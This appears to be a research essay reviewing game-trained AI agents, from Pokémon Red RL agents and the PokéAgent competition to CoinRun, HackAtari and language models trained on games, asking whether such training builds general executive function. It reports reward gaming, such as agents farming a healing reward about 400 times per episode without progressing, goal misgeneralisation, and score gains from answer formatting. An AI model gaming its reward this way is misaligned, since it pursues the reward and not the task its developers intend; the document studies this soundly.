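The designers rewarded healing because a player who never heals will not get far. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to collect this reward repeatedly. They fought wild Zubats in Mt. Moon with Leech Seed, an attack that drains the opponent's health into the attacker, while the Zubats used an attack of their own to drain health back. The battles went on almost indefinitely, and the agent kept earning rewards for restored health. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center and earned the reward again. These agents healed about 400 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City.

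Removing the healing reward fixed this. Bulbasaur agents then healed about nine times per episode, and 26% of them reached the city. But agents without the reward almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, so after a blackout they reappeared in the first town and had to walk the whole way again. The standard Squirtle agent's success rate against Misty fell from 27% to 7%, although this figure also varied widely between runs.

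The agent's performance was just as sensitive to the reward for visiting new positions. Without that reward, the agent visited about 35 positions and achieved nothing. When the reward was ten times its normal size, the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, and it beat Brock only 4% of the time.

Claude had trouble deciding when to stop advancing and train. For these agents, people made much of that decision by setting the reward for gaining a level at a hundred times the reward for reaching a new position. When the balance was wrong, the agent kept doing whatever earned reward, and people had to notice the problem and change the balance.

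### Where the plan is

Finishing the game requires much more of this help. *The Environment* sets out a route for Rubinstein's agent and diagrams which steps must come before others. Someone who knew the game through to the end chose the agent's Pokémon. It starts with Bulbasaur or Charmander because either can learn Cut. Later it picks up Lapras, which a character gives away in the Silph Co. building, because Lapras can learn both Surf, for crossing water, and Strength, for pushing boulders.

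The developers wanted to avoid scripts, meaning code that acts on the agent's behalf, but kept some for things a person understands from outside the game, such as what a move called Surf is likely to do. The remaining scripts:

- teach Surf and Strength, and use Surf outside battle
- solve the boulder puzzles
- play the flute that wakes sleeping Pokémon blocking the road
- throw away unimportant items when the bag is full
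- provide unlimited money
- handle Flash, a move that lights dark caves
- stop the agent from walking out of the last area before the final battles

In earlier versions, scripts also taught and used the move Cut, operated the lifts, supplied a drink that the player must give to a guard, raised the Pokémon to their maximum strength and switched off wild battles. The developers have since removed those scripts, so the network now plays considerably more of the game itself. They think better-tuned rewards could replace some of the remaining scripts, especially those for Surf and the flute.

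A better-tuned reward would still give the agent part of the plan. A commenter on the announcement objected that the reward already "smuggles in" outside knowledge for the Team Rocket story and the Safari Zone, two of the more complicated parts of the game. This seems right, because a reward for flipping a particular hidden switch signals that the switch matters, which is most of what a new player has to work out.

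The agent's memory also comes largely from outside its network. The network includes an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, but *RL Algorithm and Policy* says that LSTMs can remember only about 1,000 steps at best. For anything older, the software reads up to 2,560 event flags from the game's memory and gives the relevant ones to the network at every step, along with the items in the agent's bag and the number of its current location. Rubinstein's agent can't wrongly record an area as cleared, as Claude did with Mt. Moon in its own notes, because the agent's record of events comes directly from the game.

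The later story requires the agent to return to places it has already visited, and the software encourages this. An episode lasts for the whole game, but the software occasionally clears its record of the places, people and signs the agent has seen, so the agent can earn reward for exploring them again.

The network still has to find its way around, win battles and learn what to do next given a particular set of flags, none of which is trivial. But if it learns to head for a certain tower whenever one flag is on and another is off, it will look as if it is carrying out a plan, when it may only be reacting to the flags.

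### Whether a player can fail upwards

The game also supplies some of the order. One LessWrong commenter argued that Pokémon is a poor test of long-range planning because progress in it is never lost. A player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a boss, so anyone with a fair chance at each obstacle will eventually "fail upwards" to the end. On this view, the game tests whether players can solve a series of separate problems, but not whether they can break a long task into those problems themselves.

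Suppose a player must pass ten obstacles and has a 10% chance of passing each one per attempt. The player needs 100 attempts on average if progress is permanent, but about 11 billion if every failure sends the player back to the first obstacle.

The bottlenecks and dead ends that gwern pointed out count against this view. *The Environment* lists several dead ends: the player can permanently lose a vital Pokémon, fill the bag so that an essential item no longer fits, be left with only Pokémon that can't do damage, or run out of money before the Safari Zone with no way to earn more. In the example, if each failed attempt also had a 2% chance of ruining the game for good, only about 19% of players would finish.

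Bottlenecks are a problem even when progress is permanent. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7 and other models on the game, describes hoping to avoid using about 50,000 steps and $1,500 to get Claude through Mt. Moon. At the tree where the move Cut is needed, the chance of getting past by luck is so small that keeping earlier progress makes little difference.

The commenter is right about badges and bosses but wrong about the game as a whole. For Rubinstein's agent, however, the developers changed the game so that it fits the commenter's description much better. They gave the agent unlimited money and automatically discarded items for it, which removed two of the dead ends, and they used scripts to get it past several of the worst bottlenecks. The remaining game is closer to a series of separate problems, which RL with frequent rewards handles well.

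### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organised a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, that compared trained agents with language models. In its speedrunning track, entrants had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, as fast as possible. The game kept running while an agent was thinking, so slow reasoning added to its time. Six of the 22 teams beat the gym leader.

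| Player | Method | Time (h:min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz (1st) | Scripts by a language model, then imitation and RL | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | RL | 1:14:43 |
| Average human player | | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest (5th) | Language model with a harness | 2:04:29 |

In Junik Bae's winning entry, Heatz, a language model first divided the task into subgoals and wrote a test for each, so that a program could check whether the agent had reached it. The model then wrote a script to reach each subgoal, ran it, and revised it when it failed. Some scripts searched a map for the shortest path. Once all the scripts worked, Bae trained neural networks to imitate them and improved the networks with RL. The networks ended up faster than the scripts because they found shorter routes, quicker ways through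 menus, and trainers they could avoid.

So the language model did the planning before the race, and the networks learned to carry out its plans quickly. Heatz finished faster than Deepest but took more actions, 1,608 compared with 649.

The Hamburg team used PPO with an LSTM, much as Rubinstein did. Its network received a list showing which of 38 milestones it had reached, which the team describes as both the agent's memory and its current goal. The rewards covered milestones, new places, badges, money, healing, levels and damaging attacks. Every penalty they tried, even a small one for each step, made the agent play safe and stop progressing.

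Because computing power was limited, the team trained several small networks and joined them for the run. They also tried transfer learning, which means starting one network from what another has learned, but it helped little beyond very basic navigation. They reported this informally and without figures, and small networks may transfer worse than large ones. Still, it is the closest these projects come to measuring transfer, and the result was poor even within Pokémon.

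General models have improved since the competition. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 took about four times as many frames as the human record to reach the first badge of Pokémon Blue. This is hard to compare with Heatz's time because the game and rules were different.

The competition's other track consisted only of battles between two players. Entrants using RL or search again beat those using language models. The organisers' strongest RL agent, a network with 142 million parameters, had an estimated 82% chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent under the rules of the first games and 71% under those of the newest. It had trained on millions of battles with a huge variety of teams, so it could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Foul Play, the winner under the newest rules, instead used a search algorithm that its author had written to look ten or more turns ahead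 during play.

Karten and colleagues also compared the battle scores of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard tests. The average correlation was only 0.45, so skill at Pokémon battles was a rather poor guide to these models' other abilities. But the closest test had a correlation of 0.77 with battling, so the paper's description of battling as "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to the tests is too strong.

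### What finishing the game requires

If Rubinstein's report is accurate, a network with 5 million parameters can finish Pokémon Red without general executive function. The network has only encountered one game and only outputs button presses, while people or other programs mostly handle choosing subgoals, remembering progress and avoiding disasters. Finishing the game therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can plan or keep track of goals elsewhere.

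The agent finished an easier version of the game, in which scripts handled some tasks, such as pushing boulders. The original might demand more of a player without walkthroughs or shaped rewards. But the developers have already replaced several scripts with learned behaviour, and nothing suggests that teaching the network to push boulders would require an ability that also works outside Pokémon.

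These projects provide much less evidence about what training on Pokémon *cannot* produce. Pleines and colleagues did not study generalisation, since their agents always started from the same point, and they suggest randomised versions of the game as a next step. A programming job would also not be a sensible test for a network that can only press Game Boy buttons.

A language model could take such a test, and it would start training with many more abilities. In a short post, Karten (2026) says his group showed that Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, could be trained to play games from vision alone. He says they did so before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, and calls Anthropic's result a "scaled up version". That implies Anthropic trained Fable 5 in a similar way, but according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run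 Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic published no protocol or code for the run. Karten's post does not describe the rewards his group used or whether the model got better at anything besides games.

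## What single-game agents do when the game changes

Pleines and colleagues tested their agents on the same stretch of Pokémon Red they had trained on. For nearly a decade, researchers working with simpler games have trained networks from scratch on a single game, stopped the training, changed something in the game, and measured how the score changed.

An agent's score can fall when the game changes for several reasons, some much more related to executive function than others. The network may no longer recognise what is on the screen. It may have learned actions that suit only the old layout, or learned to seek something that merely accompanied the reward.

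### One network per game

In 2015, DeepMind showed that DQN could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen. The same design and training method worked for all of them, but each game had its own network, so the network that played Breakout had never been trained on Pong.

DQN's designers had written that agents like it must apply past experience to new situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers rarely checked this, because they usually trained and tested agents in identical games. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) also noted that the vast majority of work dealt with a single game, or even a single task within one.

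In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues altered Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Their changes included moving the paddle slightly higher and putting a wall in the middle of the screen. A standard deep RL agent trained on the ordinary game played the altered versions badly, even the one with the higher paddle, a change a person would hardly notice. The researchers' own system, which learned explicit rules about how objects affect one another, did much better.

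### How many levels an agent needs

These tests showed that agents could fail, but not how much variety in training would have prevented those failures. To measure this, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid every obstacle to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could train an agent on 100 levels, or 16,000, and then test it on levels it had never seen.

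They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each and repeated the experiment five times with fresh levels. The ninth agent got a new level in every episode, about two million levels. They did the same with random mazes 3 to 25 squares wide, in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around itself. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by their better network.

| Levels in training | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
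|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | | |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | | | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| A new one each time | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent was nearly perfect on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between the two had almost disappeared. That is far fewer levels than the earlier worst-case bound requires to guarantee such a small gap.

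Generalisation took longer in the mazes than in CoinRun. Even after training on 16,000 levels, the agent did 12 percentage points worse in new mazes than in familiar ones. In CoinRun, the screen shows everything the agent needs, including its speed, which the designers painted into a corner of the picture, so the network had no memory component. In a large maze, the agent has to remember where it has been, so it used an LSTM, a network with memory. Cobbe and colleagues think this need to memorise and recall makes generalisation harder, and they doubt that an LSTM is the best tool for it. The skill closest to executive function was therefore slower to carry over, although the two games differ in too many ways to show that memory was the reason.

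A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level, so the agent must explore and sometimes retrace its steps. An agent trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. The gap disappeared with more levels, and the training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. That rise is unusual, because a network that learns from labelled examples normally does worse on its training set as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large collection happens to include levels at every stage of difficulty, which helps the agent learn skills that work across levels. After about six billion steps with unlimited levels, the agent explored new levels well. So training on one game can teach a network to explore, at least within that game, if the game keeps presenting new levels.

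More levels are not the only remedy. With just 500 training levels, several methods raised the score on new ones:

- penalising large weights
- switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout)
- covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours
- rescaling the signals between layers (batch normalisation)

Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. Combining the methods added little, perhaps because they all address the same weakness. With the same training algorithm and 500 training levels, agents using a deeper network called IMPALA solved 80% of new levels, compared with 71% for agents using DQN's network design.

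However, randomness does not reliably prevent memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others in which agents memorised particular mazes despite sticky actions and random starting positions.

Cobbe's group later made Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. It let researchers repeat this kind of test in games that look and play quite differently, usually with a separate agent for each game.

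### When the coin moves

Every level of the original CoinRun has its coin at the far right, so an agent trained on it earns the same reward whether it pursues the coin or the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent could still get through the level, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for the wrong purpose.

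In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels, which is more than enough to cope with new layouts, according to Cobbe's curve. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

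Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some effect on their behavior.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was in a random place during training, and the agent ignored the coin less often as random placement became more common. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to later go for it wherever it was.

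The 100,000 levels had varied nearly everything except the coin's position. A small change to that position helped, whereas another million levels of the same type would not have. But someone has to know which feature to vary. This would be much harder in Pokémon Red than in CoinRun, because each badge always comes from the same building in the same town, after the same events.

### Atari games made easier

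If a change makes a game harder, a lower score is unsurprising because people would score lower too. Blüml and colleagues therefore made Atari games easier. They used *HackAtari*, a set of altered games made by changing values in the game's memory while it runs. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 variations of 33 games.

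One variation of Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. A variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice.

The clearest case is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position shows the ball's height. Earlier work by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found that agents rely on this cue. The usual method of displaying which parts of the screen influence a network had not revealed this, because it highlights the ball as well as both paddles. In one of the altered versions, the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agents play worse, although the change would not affect a player who was watching the ball.

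Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had each trained on one game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent scored lower than on the originals. The researchers also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games. Of the agents that learned from pixels, IMPALA's performance dropped least, but it still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

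The comparison favors people. The researchers chose these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people were likely to do well, so the 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail in general. On the wider set, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights were fixed.

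A game that has been made easier for people can still be unfamiliar to a network. An agent that has never seen a stationary car may respond to one almost at random. Its failure would then show that its competence is narrow, but not that it had learned a specific shortcut, as Blüml and colleagues tend to conclude. The evidence for a shortcut is much stronger in Pong, where the researchers removed the exact cue they suspected the agent was using.

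They suggest that IMPALA's training method probably explains its advantage. But IMPALA was also the only standard agent with a different network, and Cobbe and colleagues got a similar advantage from that network alone, so the network may explain part of IMPALA's advantage.

People's scores also fell, though less than the agents' did. The human scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Some players may have been tired, but Blüml and colleagues also wonder whether players had learned a safe path that only worked in the old maze.

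### Which of these failures concern executive function

Perception explains some of the results. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects, with their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, so ordinary agents probably fail on recoloured games because of how they process the image. Such failures are not evidence about planning or control, which is also why Marks separated Claude's poor vision from its executive function. The Pong agent's mistake is perceptual too, since it correctly moves to return the ball but takes the ball's position from the wrong object.

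Most changes to how a game works still hurt the agents that received lists of objects, so perception was not the whole problem. Among these agents, those that chose actions with decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games, but even they had trouble with others.

Actions that fit only one layout are closer to what ChristianKl meant. An agent that keeps making its old turns in a new maze resembles a person who cannot suppress a habit or switch to another approach. But many of these networks see only the last few frames and cannot change their weights during the test, so they cannot detect that the usual response has stopped working. Their failure is partly due to the network's design rather than the game it trained on. Cobbe's mazes are a fairer test because the agent had a memory it could have used to search. After training on 1,000 mazes, it still failed in about a third of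 new ones.

The agent that runs past the coin has a different problem. It gets past monsters and pits and keeps heading for the end of the level, so it may be controlling its behaviour quite well while pursuing the wrong goal. People can plan carefully for a foolish goal, so goal misgeneralisation is not a failure of executive function, although it would matter a great deal to anyone who used the agent.

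That reading assumes that the agent has a goal. The agent may only have a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way, in which case passing the coin would be another example of actions that fit the old layout. Moving the coin can't distinguish a goal from a habit, because either would take the agent past it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to block the way to the right and see whether the agent finds a way round.

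### Why a new level is not a new game

After training on enough levels, the CoinRun agent solves 98% of levels it has never seen, which it could not do by memorising routes. But it has no memory component, so it cannot hold information from one moment to the next, let alone update it. A network can therefore generalise almost perfectly to new levels without working memory, one of the core executive functions.

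This is possible because the levels have so much in common. The buttons always do the same things, touching an obstacle is always fatal, and the coin is always good and always to the right. Only the arrangement changes, so the agent can learn everything else during training and never has to work out any rules while it plays.

Even a change in level layout can hurt an agent's performance. Cobbe and colleagues describe work by Justesen and others in which agents trained on computer-generated levels and then played human-designed ones. How well they did depended strongly on which program had generated the training levels.

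A new game changes facts that stayed constant during training, such as what the buttons do, what is dangerous and what counts as progress. Players have to work these out before they can plan, usually by trying things and dropping the guesses that fail. Training on one game gives little practice at this, however many levels the game has.

Pleines and colleagues propose randomising Pokémon Red. An agent that finished a version with shuffled caves and items could not be relying on a fixed route. It could still rely on knowing that badges matter, that water beats fire and that a Pokémon Center restores health. This would be a good test of navigation and perhaps of memory, but it would not show whether the agent could make sense of a game with different rules.

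### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Julian Togelius, a New York University computer scientist who has long worked on AI and games, argued in a 2026 paper with colleagues that AI still falls short when a game changes. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, the paper argues that RL agents become experts in the exact scenarios they trained on and that a shift in colours or positions can defeat them, which matches the experiments above. Systems that plan by simulating possible moves are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games can't provide.

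The paper extends the criticism to language models. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes its prediction of "almost certain failure" when such a model meets a game it has not seen. Togelius tested language models on an updated version of an older game benchmark, and said in an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They absolutely suck. All of them." He also co-authored *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark built around a language for describing games, so that researchers can quickly write new ones that no model has practised.

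Togelius and his colleagues also apply their argument to programming, which ChristianKl thought would give better feedback than Pokémon. They regard programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests, and think AI is good at it because it has trained on it so extensively. If they are right, skill at programming could be as narrow as skill at Pokémon, though far more useful.

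Newer results have made the paper's conclusion about language models out of date, at least for small games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness let the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. ARC Prize's announcement, reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also reports that Astra scored 99% with a different harness and that it surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels.

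In one game, Astra wrote down the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. Keeping and revising such a record is close to what psychologists call updating. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, found the result impressive but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody knows yet.

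Astra is a general model, so its success is not evidence that training on one game builds this ability. That success is evidence against what Togelius and his colleagues wrote about language models, but not against their account of single-game agents.

Astra has also finished longer games, but they were famous ones. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how it won on its third attempt at NetHack, a notoriously hard game that generates a new dungeon each time. The model wrote its own harness, which weakens another of the paper's objections, that language models succeed at games only with elaborate custom software. But it had access to the game's source code, so only the dungeon was new to it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it also completed the puzzle game Portal. The game was paused while the model was thinking,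 and the enthusiast who ran the experiment says it shouldn't count as a benchmark.

The test that Togelius and his colleagues propose is much harder. A model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on any of them, in about the time a person needs. According to Popular Science, an average player can work out even unfamiliar mechanics in under ten hours, while one type of RL agent needs about 37 hours of continuous play, or four million key presses, to finish a single game. ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are far shorter than most of those 100 games, and NetHack and Portal had both been out for years when Astra played them.

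## What happens when a language model is trained on one game

The networks in the previous experiments learned only from their game. A language model has already been trained on text about mazes, plans and mistakes, and quite possibly about the game itself. It can also write out its reasoning before it acts, so reward can shape habits the model already has, as it did for the pretrained agent in Hanna and Corrado's grid world.

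### How reward changes the mix of habits

RL on language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the training run. Let y be one way of playing an episode, r(y) its return and π_ref the base model's policy. Training then tries to maximise

> E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's choices. It is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, and β sets how much moving away costs. The best policy is

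> π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a total, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π\*, the objective is β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second term is largest when π equals π\*.

So training multiplies the probability of each way of playing by a factor that grows exponentially with its return. Suppose β is 0.1 and a model has three ways of playing a game, with these invented numbers:

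| Way of playing | Share before | Return | Factor | Share after | Share after, if the model knows no route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check its notes for signs of repetition | 5% | 0.6 | 403 | 1% | 74% |
| Recall a route through the game | 20% | 0.9 | 8,103 | 98% | |
| Everything else | 75% | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.3% | 26% |

Checking notes for repetition is a general habit that would help in many tasks, while recalling the route helps only in this game. When the model can recall the route, training nearly eliminates the general habit. When it can't, the route's 20% is added to "everything else," and the same reward makes the general habit the model's usual way of playing. This loss is not visible in the score, because the run that lost the useful habit scores higher. Its average return rises from 0.36 to 0.89, compared with 0.22 to 0.50 for the run that kept it.

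Pokémon Red is probably closer to the first case, because walkthroughs of it are widely available online. The example is simpler than a real model, which could both follow a route and check its notes. It also covers only behaviour inside the game. A habit that becomes common there will help elsewhere only if other tasks also prompt the model to use it.

Three of the four main experiments below left out the penalty. The optimum then no longer depends on the base model, and unlimited training would leave only the highest-reward behaviour. But real runs are short and start from the base model. Under the natural policy gradient, an idealised form of training, the probabilities after time t are proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)). This is the formula for the optimum with a penalty, with t in place of 1/β, so a short run resembles a run with a strong penalty.

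### Four experiments that found transfer

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on small versions of either Sokoban or Tetris. A Sokoban player pushes a box onto a target but cannot pull it, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers then tested the model on rearranging three blocks (Blocksworld), shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

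In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images, on 36,000 positions from a two-player version of Snake. The model had to name the best and worst next moves in each position. They tested it on questions about pictures, including geometry problems and CLEVR+, which tests counting and arithmetic in scenes of 3D blocks.

Kuhn poker is simpler still, with three cards and only 12 situations that call for a decision. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play the game against itself, with a reward only for the final result. They then gave the model eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

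*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either Minesweeper or Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The researchers did not tell the model the rules of either game. Every five episodes, the model wrote or revised a rulebook and a strategy guide based on what had happened. After training, the researchers froze the model's weights and had it play the other game.

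| Training game | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Blocksworld, drawn as stacks | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Sokoban | GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Snake | CLEVR+ | 54.9 | 82.6 |
| Snake | Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 |
| Snake | Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| Kuhn poker | Average of eight tests | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| Frozen Lake | Minesweeper | 25.8 | 46.9 |

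Several of these gains are large. After training on Kuhn poker, the model's score on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. Improving at mathematics by playing poker is far transfer, and the small networks showed nothing comparable. Training on two more games as well raised the eight-test average only slightly further, to 44.5%.

The boards and cards in these games change from one episode to the next, and in Kuhn poker the opponent improves along with the model. The model had no single route to recall, so the experiments are more like the last column of the invented example than like training on Pokémon Red, whose map never changes.

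### Better planning or better-formatted answers

A program usually scores a model by finding the answer in the model's output and comparing it with the correct one. If training teaches the model to put the answer where the program looks, the score rises even when the answers stay the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models that other groups had trained on mathematics. Lyu scored the same outputs with publicly available scoring programs and with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer wherever it appeared. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the other program, so 82% of the gain came from a change in answer format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.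 Lyu did not test models trained on games, but the game experiments contain signs of the same problem.

The clearest evidence is in *lmgame-Bench*, where the prompt told the model to write its thoughts between one pair of tags and its action between another. With this prompt, the untrained model scored 7.0% on WebShop and the Sokoban-trained model scored 19.1%, a gain of about 12 points. When it gave only the action, the untrained model scored 37.9%, about twice the trained model's score with the original prompt. The trained model scored 41.8% when it gave only the action, which reduced the gain from training to about 4 points.

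The result was similar in Sokoban itself. Training raised the model's score from 11.3% to 24.2% when it wrote out its thoughts, but the untrained model scored 21.1% when it answered directly. With 256 test puzzles, that three-point difference could easily be chance.

The evidence for a gain in Blocksworld is stronger. When tested without written thoughts, the model that had trained with them solved 23.1% of the puzzles drawn as stacks, up from 12.8% before training. But *lmgame-Bench* also presents the same puzzles in ordinary sentences, and on that version the model's score with written thoughts did not improve (64.7% before training, 64.1% after). The blocks and moves are the same in both versions, so better planning should have raised both scores.

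One explanation is that the model learned to read diagrams, since Sokoban is also a grid of symbols. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. The researchers could not get Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to improve meaningfully at Sokoban until they replaced the grid with a list of coordinates. But learning to read diagrams would not explain why the Sokoban-trained Qwen model also improved at the puzzles written in sentences, from 34.0% to 44.9%, when it gave only its actions.

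*lmgame-Bench* also reports results for a model trained only on GSM8K. It showed little or no improvement at Sokoban, Tetris or Blocksworld, so RL on just any task was not enough. However, the GSM8K prompts did not use the tags, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of practising planning from the effect of practising the format.

In *SPIRAL*, the gain depended heavily on the starting model. After training on all three games, the average score rose by 10.5 and 10.1 points for two Qwen models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and by 8.0 for Octothinker-8B-Base, a similar model derived from Llama. It rose by only 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a Qwen model already trained in reasoning. This pattern would fit with part of the gain coming from learning to answer questions properly, although models that start out better may also have less left to gain.

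The game results support the same conclusion. Before the game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random moves won 24.5%, so many of the model's moves were probably illegal or unreadable. After training on Kuhn poker, its win rate at Pig Dice, which it had not trained on, rose from 0.2% to 98.8%. But the instruction-following version of the model won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games without any of this training. Across six games, the instruction-following version won 57.6% and the poker-trained model won 52.7%.

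Learning the format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a much larger model's winning games, which should have taught it the format just as well. Imitating games of Kuhn poker raised the eight-test average to 37.4%, six points lower than the average after playing it.

### Longer reasoning, perception and control

The average of the three picture tests rose by about 13 points after training on Snake. CLEVR+ contributed about 70% of that gain, geometry 26% and the more general mathematics tests 4%. Counting blocks in a picture takes little executive function, so the model may simply have learned to see better.

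An experiment by Xie and colleagues makes that unlikely as the main explanation. They trained a version of the model on written descriptions of Snake positions, without images, and it still reached 80.1% on CLEVR+. Snake may not be essential either, since three versions of the same model that other groups had trained on mathematics scored between 79% and 83%.

Longer reasoning is a better candidate. Several changes to the training made the model write more before answering and also raised its scores. One change was to add hints written with GPT-4o to the prompt, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating its distance in squares. The hints raised the average from 59.5% to 62.3%. Xie and colleagues take the longer answers as a sign of better thinking, but an answer can also become longer without improving. Some of the method also came from the hints, so the model did not have to discover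 that part from the reward.

*SPIRAL* shows that rewarding a model for winning can remove almost all of its reasoning. The usual version of its training compares each result with the average for that game and player position, so the model does not get credit merely for going first. Without this correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it simply named its move. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The researchers attribute this to noisy updates. The result is still similar to that of Hanna and Corrado's agent in the corridor, which stopped thinking once it could act well without it, but here the loss of reasoning also hurt performance outside the game.

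With the correction in place, useful habits seemed to spread. Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because most mathematics problems don't need them. This is the closest result in these experiments to the general habit in the invented example, although the labels don't show that the habit caused the higher scores.

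Working through cases is reasoning, which is only part of executive function. Most of these tests consist of separate questions, so the model never has to remember what it did an hour ago or abandon a plan that keeps failing. Snake training did not require this either, because each position was a separate question. Blocksworld and WebShop do involve a series of actions, but they stop after 20 and 30 actions respectively, while Claude's three-badge run of Pokémon Red took about 35,000.

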